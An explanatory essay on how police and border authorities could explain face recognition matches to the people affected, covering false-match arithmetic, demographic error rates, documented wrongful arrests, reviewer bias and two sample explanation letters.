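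The answers made nine people more confident in their vote, but most reported no change in how well they understood the system, and six felt they understood it less. No one in the study faced a decision about themselves, and neither system used face recognition, so the results are only a rough guide to what a wrongly matched person would ask.

That person's position also differs from a refused borrower's. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes seeking recourse, where people accept a decision as correct but want a better one next time, from contesting a decision they believe is wrong. A borrower may want to do either, but a man whom police have matched with a stranger has no use for recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that someone contesting a decision can also use information that isn't an explanation, such as how uncertain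 the model was.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similarly broad view. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six kinds of explanation:

- Rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- Data: what data the organisation used, and how.
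- Fairness: what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate and reliable.
- Impact: how it considered the effects on the person and on society.

Each kind of explanation can cover the process (how the organisation designed and runs the system) or the outcome (what happened in this case). Most methods in the earlier sections provide only a rationale.

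### Seven questions and their answers

The table lists questions a person might ask about a face match, along with the ICO's kind of explanation that fits each question and the record or method that could answer it.

| Question | Kind | What can answer it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I compared? | Data | The search log | Searches that nobody logged |
| With which image? | Data | The probe, any edits to it, and the stored photograph | Details that the camera didn't capture |
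| How sure was the system? | Performance, fairness | The score, threshold, gallery size and error rates | Whether the person sought was in the gallery |
| Who else came up? | Data | The candidate list, with ranks and scores | Whether anyone on it is the right person |
| What in my face? | Rationale | Hiding parts of the face and comparing again | Which property of those parts mattered |
| Who checked? | Responsibility | The reviewer's notes, training and what they saw first | How far the system's result swayed them |
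| What can I do? | Responsibility, impact | A contact, a deadline and a list of useful evidence | Whether the reviewer will be fair |

The first question has a trivial answer, because a search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery. If the gallery holds driving licence photographs, that includes most adults. The important facts are whether the search returned this person and whether anyone acted on the result, but defendants may never learn them. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders, one lawyer explained that prosecutors introduce the witness who picked the client from a set of photographs, but leave out the face search that put the client's photograph in the set.

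The image can be the weakest part of a match. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) cites guidance that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centres of the eyes. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed for Robert Dillon, a Florida man, the probe in his case was apparently an officer's photograph of a computer screen showing camera footage. The face was partly in shadow and turned to one side. Anyone who saw that picture could have judged its quality without knowing anything about neural networks.

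The question "What in my face led to the match?" has the least satisfactory answer. The operator can hide the eyes in the image and compare again. If the score changes, the operator can truthfully say that the eye region mattered, but not which of its features did. Heatmaps have the same limit, and a vision-language model asked to explain the match may invent details.

Putting all this in one letter could make it harder to understand. In a study of people subject to automated decisions, Yurrita, Draws and Balayn found a tension between information overload and understanding. Lawyers also need different information from their clients, as *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) notes. It makes sense to give the person a page of plain answers and their lawyer or expert the full record.

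### How sure was the system?

Suppose police search a gallery of one million people with a false match rate of one in a million. If the comparisons are independent, each search returns 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 false match on average. Suppose also that the person they want is in the gallery half the time, and that the system finds that person in 95% of those cases. Then

$$\text{share of matches that are right} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 1} = \frac{0.475}{1.475} \approx 32\%$$

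In 1,000 searches, police would get about 475 right matches and 1,000 wrong ones. The same false match rate would be excellent at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller instead of a million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | False matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32% |
| The person sought is in the gallery 10% of the time | 1 | 9% |
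| A stricter threshold: false match rate of one in ten million, 90% found | 0.1 | 82% |
| A gallery of 38.5 million | 38.5 | 1% |

The last gallery is as large as FACES, a Florida police database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU complaint. Police can offset the size of a gallery this large with a much stricter threshold, but a person can't tell whether they did without knowing both the gallery size and the threshold. Police rarely know how often the person they want is in the gallery, so any percentage they give is an estimate.

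The chance that a name is right also depends on the length of the candidate list. With an average of one false match, the chance of getting none is 37%, and so is the chance of getting exactly one. A list with a single name contains either the right person and no false match (0.475 × 0.37) or one false match without the right person (0.525 × 0.37), so the name is right 47.5% of the time. By the same method, a list of three names includes the right person 73% of the time, so each name has a 24% chance on average, before anyone looks at the scores. These figures assume that comparisons are independent. Real comparisons aren't fully independent, because some people have many relatives or lookalikes in the gallery, and a search for them will return more false matches than average.

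Error rates by demographic group can change the estimate further. In a 2019 study, NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Algorithms have improved since then, but differences remain. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy depends most on how many people in the gallery are from the same group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but hardly affects searches for women.

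Suppose 100,000 of the million people in the gallery belong to the matched man's group, and all the false matches come from that group. A false match rate of 10 in a million within the group gives one false match per search, as before. If the rate for his group is 50 in a million, a search returns five false matches, and only 9% of matches are right. He could not see this from an overall error rate. A high rate for his group is a good reason to give the match less weight.

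The score is a different number from these percentages. A police sergeant told the officer investigating Dillon that the software had found a "93% match on facial features", and the officer repeated this in his application for an arrest warrant. The ACLU points out in its complaint that such a score is not a probability. Suppose a vendor converts the cosine of the angle between two embeddings to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. A cosine of 0.86 then appears as 93%, and two embeddings at right angles, which are not similar at all, appear as 50%. Another vendor might show the first pair as 86%, although the evidence would be the same.

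At a passport gate, the relevant figure is the share of refused travellers who are impostors. Suppose the gate wrongly refuses 1% of honest travellers, and one traveller in 10,000 uses someone else's passport. Out of every 10,000 travellers, the gate would refuse about 100 honest ones and at most one impostor, so about 99% of those refused would be who they say they are.

### What a counterfactual can and can't tell

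A counterfactual about the threshold is easy to compute. For example, a man who scored 0.62 would not have been on the list if the threshold had been 0.65. This shows how narrowly he made the list, but he also needs the false match rate at each threshold to know what the difference means.

A counterfactual about the image is more useful, because police can often test it by searching again with another frame from the same camera. If the matched man disappears from the list, he has a strong argument against the first result. If he stays on it, he may still be the wrong man, because a lookalike would resemble the suspect in good photographs too. In Dillon's case, the restaurant manager said the suspect was a regular customer. The complaint alleges that police never looked for footage of the suspect's earlier visits, which might have shown his face more clearly.

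The gate can give a traveller practical advice, such as taking off their glasses or renewing an old passport photograph. *Contestability on the Margins* suggests that systems request more information when a decision is close to the boundary. A gate could do this by taking a second photograph whenever the first score is just below the threshold.

A counterfactual about his face does not help a man who has been wrongly matched. "You would not have matched with a wider nose" might be true, but he can't act on it, and it isn't evidence that he is innocent.

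### Which fact would have exposed the error

The ACLU complaint reports 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. The table describes five of them, with details from the complaint and from Argueta and colleagues. Dillon's account is made up of allegations from a lawsuit that was still open in July 2026.

| Person | What police relied on | What pointed the other way |
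|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | A match and an officer's visual check | He was miles away and had an alibi that police could verify |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A match and a photo lineup | He was ninth on a list of 243 candidates |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, 2022 | A match, which led to a warrant from Louisiana | He had never been to Louisiana |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | A match and a photo lineup with an old licence photograph | She was eight months pregnant, which the victim hadn't mentioned |
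| Robert Dillon, Florida, 2024 | A "93% match" and a photo lineup | He lived more than 300 miles away, and licence plate readers had not recorded his cars in the county |

Only the fact about Williams comes from the search itself. A judge would have learned from it that the software rated eight other photographs as closer matches, though this doesn't prove his innocence, because the right person can appear low on a list. The other facts have nothing to do with how the network works. A heatmap probably wouldn't have exposed any of these errors.

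The most useful part of an explanation may therefore be the time and place of the crime, because they let a person show that they were somewhere else. But this helps only if someone acts on the reply. Dillon says he told the officer on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that a scar ran from his hairline to his nose. The officer answered that he was convinced it was Dillon. According to the complaint, the officer left this call and the licence plate results out of the warrant application.

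*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) concludes that Jacksonville police treated face recognition candidates as grounds for arrest when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case, but a police report remained. An explanation should also tell people how to get their records corrected, since the consequences of a wrongful arrest can continue after the case ends.

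### Who checked the match?

People catch many false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed each of 801 untrained people 12 pairs of good photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched at a given threshold, and three showed the same person.

| Pairs shown | Judged to be the same person |
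|---|---|
| Strangers who match only at a lenient threshold (false match rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000) | 8.5% |
| Strangers who still match at a strict one (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million) | 21% |
| The same person | 67% |

A stricter threshold leaves only the closest lookalikes, so each remaining error is harder for a reviewer to catch, but fewer errors get through in total. In a million comparisons of strangers, about 900 fall in the lenient range, and reviewers would accept 77 of them at the measured rate. Only nine fall in the strict range, and reviewers would accept about two. Mistakes on the strict pairs varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, although they were about equally accurate.

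In the earlier search, these rates would leave 318 right matches and 210 wrong ones out of 1,000 searches. Review would raise the share of right matches from 32% to 60%, but it would also reject a third of the right ones. With blurred police images, the improvement would probably be smaller, though trained examiners might do better than these volunteers.

The reviewers in this experiment didn't know what the algorithm had decided. Police reviewers usually do, and knowing affects their judgment. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) describes two experiments on this. Howard and colleagues found that showing people an earlier decision about a pair of faces changed the standard by which they judged it. Fysh and Bindemann found that correct identifications on the screen made people more accurate and misleading ones led to more errors. A reviewer who has seen "93% match" is therefore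 a weaker check than one who hasn't, so the explanation should state what the reviewer saw before deciding.

A witness isn't an independent check either. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students learn a man's face from photographs and then look for him among six pictures. In most of these lineups, he was replaced by the stranger whom a face recognition network had ranked closest to him. Students wrongly picked this stranger 8% to 9% of the time when he came from a gallery of 500 or 5,000 images, and 20% of the time when he came from a gallery of 24,000. Police galleries are far larger, so their lookalikes may be even closer.

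The other five pictures in a police lineup make this worse. Police choose them to resemble the suspect, who resembles the criminal, so the suspect is usually the closest match to the witness's memory. The witness then repeats the algorithm's mistake. In response, Indiana passed a law that forbids a lineup after a face search unless police have other evidence against the suspect.

### Should police use explanation tools?

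Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, argue that it is riskier for police to go without explainable AI tools than to use and improve them. All four work at Europol, the EU's police agency. They write that police increasingly base decisions on AI outputs, which nobody understands without explanations. Explanations can reveal, for example, that a deepfake detector has learned to recognise the size and format of fake images. They expect innocent people whom a system has wrongly flagged to benefit most from explanations.

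They also acknowledge that no method guarantees a faithful explanation, that different methods give conflicting explanations, and that an impressive explanation can lead an officer to accept a wrong output. Officers also tend to accept explanations that confirm what they already believe.

Their argument is strong for developers and auditors, who can test a fault on thousands of images and discard an explanation that turns out to be wrong. It is much weaker for an officer who has one suspect and may mistake a heatmap for further evidence. Zocholl and colleagues also pass on advice to give police a single number where possible, but Dillon's case shows that this can go badly wrong.

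Police can disclose the records of the search even if they don't use heatmaps. A sensible rule would let developers, auditors and defence experts use explanation tools freely, but withhold the results from investigating officers until they have other evidence.

### Two model explanations

Matulionyte (2024), in *Increasing transparency around facial recognition technologies in law enforcement*, proposes criteria for how much transparency different uses of face recognition need. A refusal at a gate usually costs a few minutes, so a short note is enough:

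> At 10:42 today, gate 7 took your photograph and compared it with the one in your passport. The similarity score was 0.37, below the 0.42 needed to open the gate, so the gate sent you to an officer, who checked your passport and let you through. This does not mean we suspect you of anything. Our gates refuse about one in 100 people who are using their own passport, and about two in 100 women over 60. Almost everyone they refuse is who they say they are. The officer photographed you again without your glasses, and that photograph scored 0.55. The glasses may have caused the refusal, but the light was also different. We can't tell you which part of your face made the difference. Next time, you can take off your glasses or go straight to the staffed desk. If a gate refuses you again, a new passport photograph may help. You can ask to see both photographs or request a review by writing to the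 address below, and we will answer within 14 days.

The explanation of a police match needs more detail. Police may have to delay the explanation to protect an investigation, but they can show the same text to the judge when they request a warrant. The one-in-four estimate comes from the earlier calculation for a list of three.

> We are investigating a theft at a shop in Mill Street on 3 March at about 4:15 p.m. A camera filmed the man we are looking for. On 5 March an analyst brightened one blurred frame and compared it with photographs of one million people. Your 2019 licence photograph was among the results. We enclose it with the original frame and the brightened copy. Three people scored above the search's threshold of 0.40, and your score of 0.62 was the second highest. This is not a 62% chance that you are the man. We estimate that about one in four people on a list like this is the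 person we want. The true figure may be lower for you, because the software confuses men of your age and ethnicity more often than others. When we covered the eyes in the frame, your score fell to 0.35, so the area around the eyes mattered, but we don't know why. Two trained examiners compared the photographs before they saw any scores. One thought they showed the same man, and the other was unsure. We have no other evidence against you, and we will not arrest you or show your picture to a witness because of this result. You do not have to reply, and you can speak to a lawyer first. It would help us to know where you were at 4:15 p.m. that day, and whether you have a scar or tattoo that the man in the film does not. An officer from outside the investigation will review your reply within 14 days. If we matched the wrong person, we will correct our records and confirm this to you in writing.
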